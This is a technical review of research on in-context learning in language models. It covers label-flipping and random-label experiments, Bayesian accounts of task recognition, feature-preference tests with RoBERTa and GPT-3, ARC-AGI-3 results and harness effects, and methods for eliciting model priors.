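The trivia examples can't have taught GPT-3 the answers to other questions, so they must have helped by showing what kind of answer to give. The word puzzles look more like learning, because GPT-3 could rarely do them from an instruction alone, and Brown and colleagues thought such artificial tasks unlikely to appear in its training data. But even with 100 examples it couldn't reverse a word, although the rule is easy to state. GPT-3 reads text in tokens that usually cover much of a word, which makes single letters hard to access. However, the other puzzles have the same difficulty, so this can't be the whole explanation.

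The results on language understanding were just as uneven. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight such tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, an older model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. On the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, and rewording the prompt didn't help. GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text.

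Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 had learned these tasks from the prompt or recognised them from training. The possibilities ranged from having seen nearly identical examples in training to learning a skill from scratch, and they suspected that the answer varied by task. They thought translation must have been learned in pretraining, while unscrambling words might be learned from the prompt.

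### Examples as evidence about a hidden task

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two explanations their usual names. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a task, then applies what it knows from pretraining. In task learning, it uses them to learn a new mapping from inputs to labels. Their experiments with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models suggest that both happen. Recognition alone gave better-than-trivial results but did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared in larger models and improved with more examples.

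The best-known theory of recognition comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their theory relies on documents being coherent. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model that infers the kind of document can predict the next word better. Xie and colleagues call this hidden kind of document a concept. Suppose a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". No biography looks like this, but the same concept explains every line and makes "Polish" the likely next word.

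The model's prediction is then an average over all the concepts it knows:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The second factor is the posterior probability of each concept, which changes with the examples according to the odds formula. After n examples, the likelihood ratio between a rival concept and the true one is exp(n × r), where r is the average logarithm of the ratio per example. If each example is half as probable under the rival as under the true concept, ten examples reduce the rival's odds by a factor of 1,024. With enough examples, the posterior probability of every concept except the true one becomes negligible.

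But prompts differ from ordinary documents. A jump between examples, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", is improbable under any concept and adds noise to the evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still finds the true concept if each example carries more information about it than the jumps can obscure. Longer examples help because the noise per example is limited, while the information accumulates over its words. The inputs are also evidence, so even unlabelled reviews would suggest a task about reviews. In experiments on a small artificial data set, both transformers and an older kind of network learned in context, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training data.

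The proof assumes that the true concept is among those in the pretraining data and has a nonzero prior probability. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, make a similar assumption, that pretraining data is a mixture of hidden tasks. They calculate how many examples a model needs and also conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. Neither theory provides a way to determine whether a particular real task was in the mixture. The set of concepts might also be very broad. If it includes "sort these texts into two groups by any property and name the groups with any two words", a model can identify a task that nobody has written down, and the difference between identifying and learning becomes small.

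### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the labels in a prompt need to be correct. They used six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, including GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-3, and 26 data sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt had 16 examples, with either correct or randomly drawn labels.

Random labels usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In the follow-up tests, prompts with only wrong labels still gave most of the benefit of correct ones. For GPT-J on multiple choice, they preserved 97% of the improvement over no examples. Accuracy also hardly rose after about eight examples. Some drops were larger, with GPT-J losing nearly 14 points from random labels on a set of financial news sentences and nearly 10 on classification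 when every label was wrong.

Other changes to the prompt mattered more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. When the prompt no longer paired texts with labels, the model did about as poorly as with no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show which labels are possible, what the texts are like and how to format the answer. If learning is strictly defined as capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels, their models might not have learned a new task.

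The evidence from random labels is weaker than it looks, because accuracy depends only on which label the model gives the highest probability. An ideal learner might see random labels on film reviews and become 99% sure that they are random. If they are random, each label has probability 0.5. If the remaining 1% of its belief is in "label by tone", with labels wrong 10% of the time, a favourable review gets the positive label with probability 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.504. The learner has lost nearly all its confidence in the label, but its accuracy is unchanged. Random labels favour no mapping over another, so the prior decides the answer. The experiment shows that the models had a useful prior, but not whether consistent labels would have overcome it.

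### Flipped and meaningless labels

Flipped labels are a better test because every example contradicts the prior in the same direction. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports a Google team's experiments on five model families. In one series, the team used prompts with 16 examples per label and swapped a growing share of the labels. When all of them were swapped, every favourable review was labelled "negative". The team still scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the swapped examples would score below 50%.

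Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% in text-davinci-002, a model from OpenAI's InstructGPT family. The lowest score for Google's PaLM models was 31%. Small models barely changed their answers. All the GPT-3 models, even the largest, fell roughly to chance at worst, so the examples could cancel their prior but not reverse it.

The Google team concluded that the ability to override the prior emerges with size. The PaLM comparison supports this best, because the three models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, had the same data and training procedure. The evidence across model families is less clear. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and did not flip its answers, while text-davinci-002 was trained differently and OpenAI hasn't published its size.

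In another series of experiments, the team replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, like "foo" and "bar". Large models lost very little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, the two smaller PaLM models scored at chance with these labels, and the largest scored well above chance.

These results require less learning than they may seem to. A model that can already tell favourable reviews from hostile ones needs to learn only one yes-or-no fact from the prompt, whether "foo" means favourable. Everything difficult about the task can still come from pretraining. The same is true of flipped labels. Tasks with no familiar categories give stronger evidence of learning. The largest models could also learn from examples to sort lists of numbers into two classes by a linear rule, and *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language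 Models* (2026) found that models can learn new numerical functions from a prompt.

Instruction tuning (fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions) improved the smallest PaLM model by 9.6 points on meaningless labels, nearly to the level of a model almost eight times larger. But no instruction-tuned PaLM model fell below chance on flipped labels, so the tuning also made the meanings of ordinary labels harder to override.

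### Replications on models of 2025 and 2026

Later experiments mostly confirm that familiar labels are hard to override, though their results differ on how hard. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, even with as many examples as the experiment allowed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion weights. On a set of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.5% with eight correctly labelled examples and 47.4% with eight flipped ones.

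Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompts can't override the meaning of labels in models of this size. Part of the argument rests on the semantic override rate, which was exactly zero everywhere. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do, so it is zero by definition and isn't evidence. The accuracies are informative, but 47.4% is what we would see if eight examples had just cancelled the prior. On reviews, one flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40. The experiment didn't test more than eight examples, while the Google team had used 32 for a task with two labels.

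One of Krishna Kumar's results also supports Min and colleagues. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.6% without examples, 78.4% with correctly labeled examples and 71.6% with every label flipped. The mislabeled examples still raised its score by 31 points, presumably because they contained other information it needed about the task.

Small models can sometimes do better than this. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared transformers with state-space models, which carry information forward in a running summary instead of looking back at earlier words. On tasks about understanding a given text, all the models got better at giving the flipped answers as the number of examples grew, including some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights. Improvement is weaker than complete reversal, but the result is still evidence against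 a fixed minimum size. Performance also depends on the task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with the yes and no answers swapped. Prompting struggled badly, and fine-tuning did much better.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) repeated the random-label test on six models with 0.8 billion to 8 billion weights and again found that random labels did little harm. Giving all eight examples the same label did far more. After eight examples labelled "cat", the models got at most 12% right on descriptions of dogs, compared with 51% to 86% after balanced labels. Qwen3-8B got none right after eight "cat" labels, but 42% when one of the eight was changed to "dog".

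An ideal learner might do the same, because "always answer cat" is a simple rule that fits every example. Liu therefore also labelled the examples with a mixture of five words like "foo" and "vex". Four models then put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian account, arguing that a Bayesian learner should learn nothing about the task from varied nonsense. But the learner can still learn which words serve as labels, as Min and colleagues had found, and "dog" is not one of them. The result shows how strongly the visible labels restrict the answer, and an account based on hidden tasks would have to include this effect.

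Liu also read the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B as if they were the final output. The right animal ranked first in those layers nearly every time, even after eight "cat" labels, but later layers replaced it. So the model had recognised the animal before the labels overrode the answer. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes recognition and learning to different attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier words. If both run in the same model, the practical question is which one determines the answer on a given task.

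The prior can also affect more unusual tasks. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers disturbed a model's internal activity by dropping values or adding noise, and used one example to teach it names for the two disturbances. Qwen3-32B learned better when the names were correct than when they were swapped. Gemma4-31B showed the same pattern much more weakly. These are the largest models in the recent experiments discussed here, and the leading commercial systems of 2026 may behave differently.

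### Prompts with hundreds of examples

According to the odds formula, enough consistent examples will overcome any nonzero prior. If a model's prior for flipped labels is low but not zero, a few hundred examples should be more than enough. If its answers stay near chance after that, either its prior for flipped labels is zero or it isn't combining the evidence as the formula assumes.

Agarwal and colleagues ran experiments with prompts of this length in 2024. Liu cites them as showing that many examples can overcome a model's biases, while Krishna Kumar cites them as showing that smaller models struggle to override label meanings even with hundreds of examples. Both could be right if model size matters here as it did for PaLM. Liu's own test of a longer prompt was inconclusive. With 16 identical labels instead of eight, Pythia-1B still got every contrary case wrong, but it also did worse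 with balanced labels, which suggests that the longer prompt was itself a problem.

Long prompts can also help without teaching anything. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) found that examples often bring out test data that a model memorised in training, and that the texts of the examples do this more than their labels. Where prompting beat zero-shot performance, the improvement was very strongly correlated with the amount of memorised data. This doesn't prove that memorisation caused the improvement, but it is a serious concern for tests built from public collections of reviews and questions. In 2020, a programming error left some test material in GPT-3's training data, but its developers found little effect on most scores.

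### ARC-AGI and rules meant to be new

The ARC-AGI benchmarks use puzzles with unfamiliar rules, so that a model is less likely to recognise a task it already knows. François Chollet created them, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs them. In versions 1 and 2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. This tests few-shot learning without familiar label words that could hint at the task.

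Version 3 replaces the grid pairs with simple turn-based games. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the solver gets no instructions and has to discover by acting what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. People with no preparation solved all 135 games. The score for each level compares the number of actions with that of a human, the second-best of ten first-time players:

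score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Reasoning between actions doesn't lower the score. Version 3 therefore measures how much a solver has to observe before it knows what to do, and its percentages aren't comparable with those of earlier versions.

Early in 2025, version 2 still looked far harder for models than version 1, as Alberto recalls in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from July 2026. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% on version 2 the same month. Version 3 came out in March 2026, and scores on it rose even faster:

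| Date | Model | Score on version 3 | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | ARC Prize, official set-up |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | ARC Prize, official set-up |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | ARC Prize, official set-up |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI, with its own settings |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize, Standard harness |
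| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | ARC Prize, Provider Adapter |

A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game, passes its moves to the game and determines how much of the earlier play it can still see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with a Standard harness that lets the model keep notes as it plays. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that ARC Prize also recorded a score of 99.9% using an adapter for the provider's own features. The Standard score is better for comparing developers. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* separates the results that ARC Prize has verified from those that outsiders submit.

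The two July results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the same weights, show how much the harness can matter. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to rediscover the rules again and again. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

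Chollet accepted general settings like these, which any customer can use, if developers report them along with the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejects harnesses built for the benchmark because their designers can supply the knowledge needed to solve it. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

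### What a high score shows when developers can train on similar puzzles

Training can supply that kind of knowledge too. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of version 3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility but notes that there is no evidence the company used the actual test games. ARC Prize attributes the improvement to better reasoning. It saw Opus 5 translate games into algebra and write equations for reflections, which it had not seen a model do before.

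A solver that already expects keys to open doors needs fewer actions to confirm it and so scores higher, whether the expectation comes from broad experience or from thousands of practice games. The score can't distinguish between these two explanations. No test could remove such expectations altogether, because every learner needs some, and people bring theirs from ordinary life and other games. A high score does show that a model can quickly find the right rule among those its expectations make plausible. How far this ability extends depends on how different the test is from the training.

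The Decoder describes one attempt to find out, using Witness, a private set of puzzle games created by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with two rival models, and its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It had no observations to learn from, so this was recognition. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

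Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though results on Witness don't show what data Anthropic used, and one weak result on one game is little evidence. A more direct test would use games that look conventional but break a convention, such as one where the key locks the door. As with flipped labels, the model's expectations would then lead to different moves than its observations, and the number of actions it took before it started following its observations would indicate how strong the expectations were.

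## Experiments with ambiguous examples

Flipped labels test whether a model will give up a familiar rule when every example contradicts it. Ambiguous examples show which of two rules it chooses when the examples support both equally. The design works for prompts and for fine-tuning. With tone and length as the two features, the steps are:

1. Choose the two features.
2. Build examples in which both predict the label. Every long favourable review gets a 1, and every short hostile review gets a 0.
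3. Check that the model can learn each feature alone. For length, this means giving a fresh copy of the model reviews in which long ones get a 1 and short ones a 0, whatever their tone.
4. Take the model that saw the ambiguous examples and test it on short favourable reviews and long hostile ones, where the features disagree.

If the model gives 83 of 100 test reviews the label that tone predicts, its measured preference for tone is 83%, and the other 17% of its answers follow length. With 100 reviews, the sampling error is about seven points either way. Half of the reviews should be short and favourable and half long and hostile. If they were all short and favourable, a model that answered 1 to everything would appear to follow tone perfectly.

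The number of disambiguating examples needed to change a model's answers measures the strength of its preference better than the percentage of answers that follow tone. A model that always gives its most probable answer could follow tone on every review even if it considered tone only slightly more likely than length. A preference of 83% therefore doesn't mean that the model's prior for tone is 0.83.

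### Why each feature needs its own check

Suppose the alternative to tone is whether the review has an even number of letters. A language model would probably follow tone on nearly every test review because it is bad at counting letters. This would look like a very strong preference for tone, even though the model couldn't use the alternative. The check in step 3 would reveal the problem, because the model would score about 50% on letter counts alone.

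Partial ability to judge a feature also distorts the result. With only two labels, every mistake about length counts as an answer that follows tone. If a model uses length but judges it correctly only 70% of the time, it will appear to follow tone 30% of the time.

The check also has to use the same amount of training as the main experiment. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained a small transformer on 18-bit strings labeled by whether the number of 1s in nine hidden positions was odd or even. With 80,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, the transformer got 50.1% of new strings right. With ten times as many steps on the same number of examples, it got every new string right. A researcher who ran only the shorter training might conclude that the transformer couldn't learn the rule.

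*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar check to preferences between animals. The researchers train a model to choose one animal, such as the dolphin, in 2,000 pairs of images. They then show it six animals at a time and count how often it chooses the dolphin, where chance would give one in six. They also ask it to find the dolphin by name, to distinguish a preference for dolphins from a change in how well it recognises them. A comparison model trains on the same pairs but chooses the dolphin in only half of them, so any general effect of training should appear in both models.

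### Linguistic and surface features in RoBERTa

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the full design to study how pretraining changes a model's preferences. They worked with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and made 20 tasks by pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features. The linguistic features included whether the main verb ends in "-ing" and whether the sentence contains an adjective. The surface features included whether the sentence contains the word "the", how long it is, and whether it is in title case, with each word capitalized.

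In one task, every training sentence with an "-ing" main verb also contained "the", and no other training sentence did. Each test sentence had only one of these two features. The researchers generated the test sentences from new templates so that a model couldn't succeed by recognising a familiar sentence pattern. They scored each model with a correlation that is −1 if the model always follows the surface feature ("the") and 1 if it always follows the linguistic one (the "-ing" main verb). A model that followed the linguistic feature on 83% of a balanced test would score about 0.66.

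They pretrained twelve models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version of RoBERTa, which they estimate had seen about 30 billion words. Most models passed the single-feature checks almost perfectly, even with little pretraining, but models with fewer than 100 million words learned two linguistic features poorly. They excluded any result where the model scored below 0.7 on either feature alone.

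When all the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface features, although they could learn the linguistic ones. Only the public RoBERTa followed the linguistic features with some regularity, and it still often chose the surface ones. So the preference began to change somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining, long after the models could learn the linguistic features.

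To measure how strong the preference was, the researchers replaced up to 1% of the training examples (100 in a set of 10,000) with disambiguating ones that supported the linguistic feature.

| Words of pretraining | Share of disambiguating examples at which the linguistic feature took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
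| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already changing at 0% |

The direction of this trend is clearer than the exact point where the change occurs. Another team trained the public RoBERTa, and its data included news and web text that the other models lacked. Warstadt and colleagues also considered smaller networks for the smaller data sets, so the amount of text may not be the only difference between rows. The shares are hard to convert into prior odds because the ambiguous examples keep rewarding the surface rule during fine-tuning.

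The preference also varied greatly between pairs of features. Most models chose the linguistic feature over sentence length, even without disambiguating examples, but strongly preferred title case to the linguistic features. The public RoBERTa usually ignored the word "the" even when that word predicted every label. A general "surface bias" is therefore an average over pairs with quite different results, and it would have been different if the experimenters had chosen other features.

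### How predictive a feature is and how easy it is to extract

The smaller RoBERTa models could detect the form of the main verb but still relied on easier features. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the feature a model relies on depends on how easily the model can extract each feature from the text and how much evidence the training examples provide against the wrong feature.

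To measure ease of extraction, they used a method from Voita and Titov (2020), *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose we want to send someone the labels for a set of sentences that they already have. We send the labels in blocks, and after each block, both sides train the same classifier on the labels sent so far. Its predictions let us compress the next block. A label takes one bit to send if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.014 bits if the probability is 0.99. If the classifier learns a feature from few examples, the total message is short.

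Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained language models to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 data sets. In one group of data sets, the true rule was that the verb must agree with its subject. The grammatical training sentences also shared some easier feature, such as starting with a word like "often". The researchers then added ungrammatical sentences that had the easier feature, varying their share from 0.1% to 50%, and recorded the smallest share at which the model became almost perfect.

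The easier the true feature was to extract relative to its rival, the fewer of these disambiguating sentences the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings. When the true feature was the easier one, the models used it even without disambiguating sentences. BERT and another model, T5, scored above 99% on every true feature when tested on it alone, so an inability to learn the features does not explain their failures. A system based on older word representations could learn only 11 of the 20, which makes its results harder to interpret.

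The researchers calculated this measure of ease by training the same kind of model on each feature, so it isn't independent of what it predicts. They found that when two features compete, the model tends to use the one it learns quickly on its own. They did not establish that ease of extraction causes this preference, and suggested testing this by changing how easy a feature is to extract before fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the measure to GPT-2 models trained by reinforcement learning and concludes that this training also favors features that are easier to extract.

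Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied the two factors independently in artificial data. Each example contained two hidden numbers, and the sign of each predicted the label with a chosen accuracy. The researchers wrote each number into the input at a chosen scale. A larger scale made a number easier for the network to pick up without changing how accurately its sign predicted the label.

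When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks favoured the one with the larger scale. If the difference in scale was large enough, they could favour that feature even when it was less accurate. Some reliance on the less accurate feature was justified because the two were correlated, so the researchers compared each network with the best possible classifier and counted only the excess reliance as bias. This bias was greater in deeper networks and relatively small in linear ones.

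Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In their simplified calculation, a linear network is equally sensitive to both features at any scale. A network with ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

a × μ

Here a is the feature's scale, and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, which grows with the feature's accuracy. In the set-up, μ is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. According to the formula, the weaker feature has more influence once its scale is about 1.24 times the stronger one's. The calculation gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

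The effect also appeared in images. An image network relied too much on the colour of a large object, even though the colour of a smaller object predicted the label more accurately. In bird photographs, the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how accurately the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on pictures where the bird and background indicated different labels fell much further than an ideal classifier's would have. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy, as we would expect if the network had relied on the background too much because it was easy to extract.

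A feature's predictiveness and its availability (how easily a network can extract it) are harder to separate in practice than in these artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how closely a shortcut matched the true label and found that the shortcut's measured availability was higher when the match was closer. This measure of availability may therefore partly reflect predictiveness.

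The balance between the two factors also depends on the architecture. Paren used rules like the one about odd and even counts, and made them harder by lengthening the string or less predictive by adding wrong labels. The transformer was less sensitive to wrong labels and more sensitive to length than a plain network without attention. When two such rules competed and there were at least 80,000 examples, both networks learned to use the better one. More data corrected the preference here, where the training examples did distinguish the rules.

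Both networks were trained on 8,000 examples in which five short rules were right 60% of the time and one rule was always right. They fitted the training data almost perfectly but often failed to use the perfect rule if its string was ten bits or longer. With an endless supply of fresh examples, the plain network improved, but the transformer often got worse. The transformer also had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

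### Sentiment and its rivals in GPT-3

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) applied the design to prompts. They compared davinci, the original GPT-3 model, with text-davinci-002, which had different pretraining data and additional instruction tuning. Each prompt contained eight examples labelled 0 and eight labelled 1, and either of two features predicted every label. They then tested the models on 1,200 items where the features disagreed, and averaged the results over three sets of examples.

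The prompt itself also creates some biases. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists preferences for the most frequent label, the most recent label and common words, as well as a tendency to copy words from the examples. Si and colleagues balanced the labels, shuffled the examples and adjusted the label probabilities to reduce such effects.

The review tests set sentiment against features such as length, final punctuation, words in capitals, and whether the review came from a film site or from Yelp, which covers restaurants and services. The models nearly always followed sentiment. When the other feature was final punctuation, davinci followed sentiment on 98.3% of items and text-davinci-002 on 99.1%. When it was length, as in the example at the start of this report, the figures were 98.4% and 98.6%. The only close result was for the source of the review, where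 davinci followed sentiment on 56.1% of items.

The researchers then tried to make the models use the rival feature. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words like "short" and "long", stated the rule in an instruction, or added an explanation to each example, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark". In a further test, they replaced half of the 16 examples with disambiguating ones. The table gives the share of text-davinci-002's answers that followed the rival feature instead of sentiment:

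| Rival feature | No change | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Eight disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the review | 7.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Length | 1.4% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% | 23.9% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 3.4% | About 15% | 49.5% | 2.0% |

Si and colleagues did not test whether the models could learn each feature alone, but these results partly answer that question. When an instruction or the label words named the source of the review, text-davinci-002 classified by source almost every time. It could clearly recognise the source, so its original 92.4% for sentiment reflected a real preference, which a single sentence could override. The model also showed at least some ability to classify by length, although the instruction that named length had much less effect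 than the label words.

Final punctuation is different, because no change to the prompt raised its share above half. Eight disambiguating examples made almost no difference, whereas an ideal learner that could see the punctuation would need an extremely strong prior to be so little affected by them. The model may have been bad at using the final punctuation mark, so we know less about its preference than the figure of 99.1% suggests.

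The same doubt affects the tests on other kinds of text. In one, the models judged whether one sentence implied another, and the rival features included the sentences' lengths, the words they shared, and whether the text came from government documents or fiction. Davinci mostly followed the rival features, while text-davinci-002 mostly followed the meaning. Even when half of the examples favoured meaning over the rival feature, davinci followed meaning on only 53% of items. But Brown and colleagues had already found GPT-3 weak at comparing two texts, so inability could explain much of why davinci seemed to prefer shallow features. In the tests on toxic comments, text-davinci-002 seemed to have no clear preference, but an instruction to judge toxicity raised the share of items on which it followed toxicity only from 46% to 60%. The model may have been poor at recognising what the data set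 counted as toxic.

Across all tasks, explanations increased text-davinci-002's use of the rival feature by an average of 33.8 percentage points. Label words and instructions each raised it by about 24 points, and disambiguating examples raised it by 21. For davinci, instructions lowered use of the rival feature by 2.4 points, while disambiguating examples raised it by 18.6. Instructions therefore worked at least as well as disambiguating examples for text-davinci-002, which is instruction-tuned, but not for davinci.

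### Ambiguous requests to newer models

Several papers from 2026 test newer models on ambiguous requests, without controlled pairs of features. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models programming tasks whose descriptions left out necessary details, and collected several programs for each task. The programs varied more than they did for complete descriptions. But on one set of tasks, all ten programs for a task behaved identically in 50.3% to 73.0% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the tasks. In these cases the programs all followed one reading of a description that allowed others, so a developer who checked for ambiguity by looking for disagreement between programs would miss it.

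*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often identify an ambiguous question when asked whether it was ambiguous, but rarely revealed any uncertainty about its meaning when asked the question itself. Giving them retrieved documents improved their answers but made them less likely to ask for clarification. A model that answers consistently may therefore still have another reading available.

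A few examples in the prompt can change how a model interprets a question. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a case in which developers asked their base model an awkwardly worded Russian question about how long crows incubate their eggs. Without examples, the model gave the number of eggs. With one example it gave the breeding season, and with two it gave the incubation time, as the developers wanted. This is one anecdote, but it shows why a preference measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

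When shape and colour fit the examples of a category equally well, people usually assume that shape defines the category. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) tested this preference in models that accept both images and text, using either images or written descriptions as examples. In most cases, the models favoured shape more strongly when the examples were images.

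Shape and colour also differ in more than one way, as do tone and punctuation. A review's tone affects many of its words, while its final punctuation mark is a single symbol, and people probably sort reviews by tone far more often in the pretraining data. Testing tone against punctuation can't show which of these differences causes the model's preference. Hermann and colleagues could attribute the preference to scale because they changed only the scale, but nobody can change how often reviews were sorted by tone in the data a language model has already been trained on. The model may also be following a feature that the experimenters never considered, such as enthusiasm, which goes with both favourable reviews and exclamation marks. Its answers would then split between tone and punctuation on test items where the two disagree, and the percentages alone would look like a weak preference for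 one of them.

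## Recovering a model's prior from how it extrapolates

Two-feature tests compare only rules the experimenter chose in advance, but a prior covers every rule a model could follow. Three other methods try to recover more of the prior from a model's guesses about cases it hasn't seen. Iterated in-context learning uses each answer to build the next prompt. Gaussian-process scoring compares numerical guesses with those of statistical models whose priors are known. The inductive bias probe trains a model on many small random data sets and checks which inputs it treats alike.

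### Turning answers into new questions

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted a technique that psychologists use on people. They told GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) a man's current age and asked what age he would live to. If it answered 80, they drew a new current age at random between 1 and 80 and asked again with that age. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each.

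The early answers depend on the starting age, but this influence should fade until the answers follow the model's prior over lifespans. This assumes that the model samples from its posterior. If, for a man of a given age, that posterior makes death at 80 twice as likely as death at 60, the model must answer 80 twice as often as 60.

Suppose the answers in one round already follow the prior. Drawing an age from each answer produces pairs of lifespan and age in the proportions that the model assigns to them. If the model is then given only the ages and samples a lifespan for each, the new pairs have the same proportions, so the next round's answers also follow the prior. Chains that start from a different distribution approach the prior, as long as any answer can eventually lead to any other. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

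For example, suppose a learner knows that a coin is either heads-heavy, with 90% heads, or tails-heavy, with 10% heads. Its prior for heads-heavy is 80%. In each round it sees one toss and names a type, and the experimenter tosses a coin of that type for the next round. The posterior for heads-heavy is 97% after a head and 31% after a tail. If the first toss comes from a tails-heavy coin, the learner names heads-heavy with probability 37% in the first round, 57% in the second, 68% in the third and 74% in the fourth. If it comes from a heads-heavy coin, the probabilities are 91%, 86%, 83% and 82%. Both series approach the prior of 80%.

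The procedure can fail to recover the prior if the learner always names the more probable type. With a prior of 80% on heads-heavy, the learner says heads-heavy after a head and tails-heavy after a tail, so in the long run it names each type half the time. With a prior of 95%, it says heads-heavy even after a tail, so the chain ends up at heads-heavy 100% of the time.

### What GPT-4's chains produced

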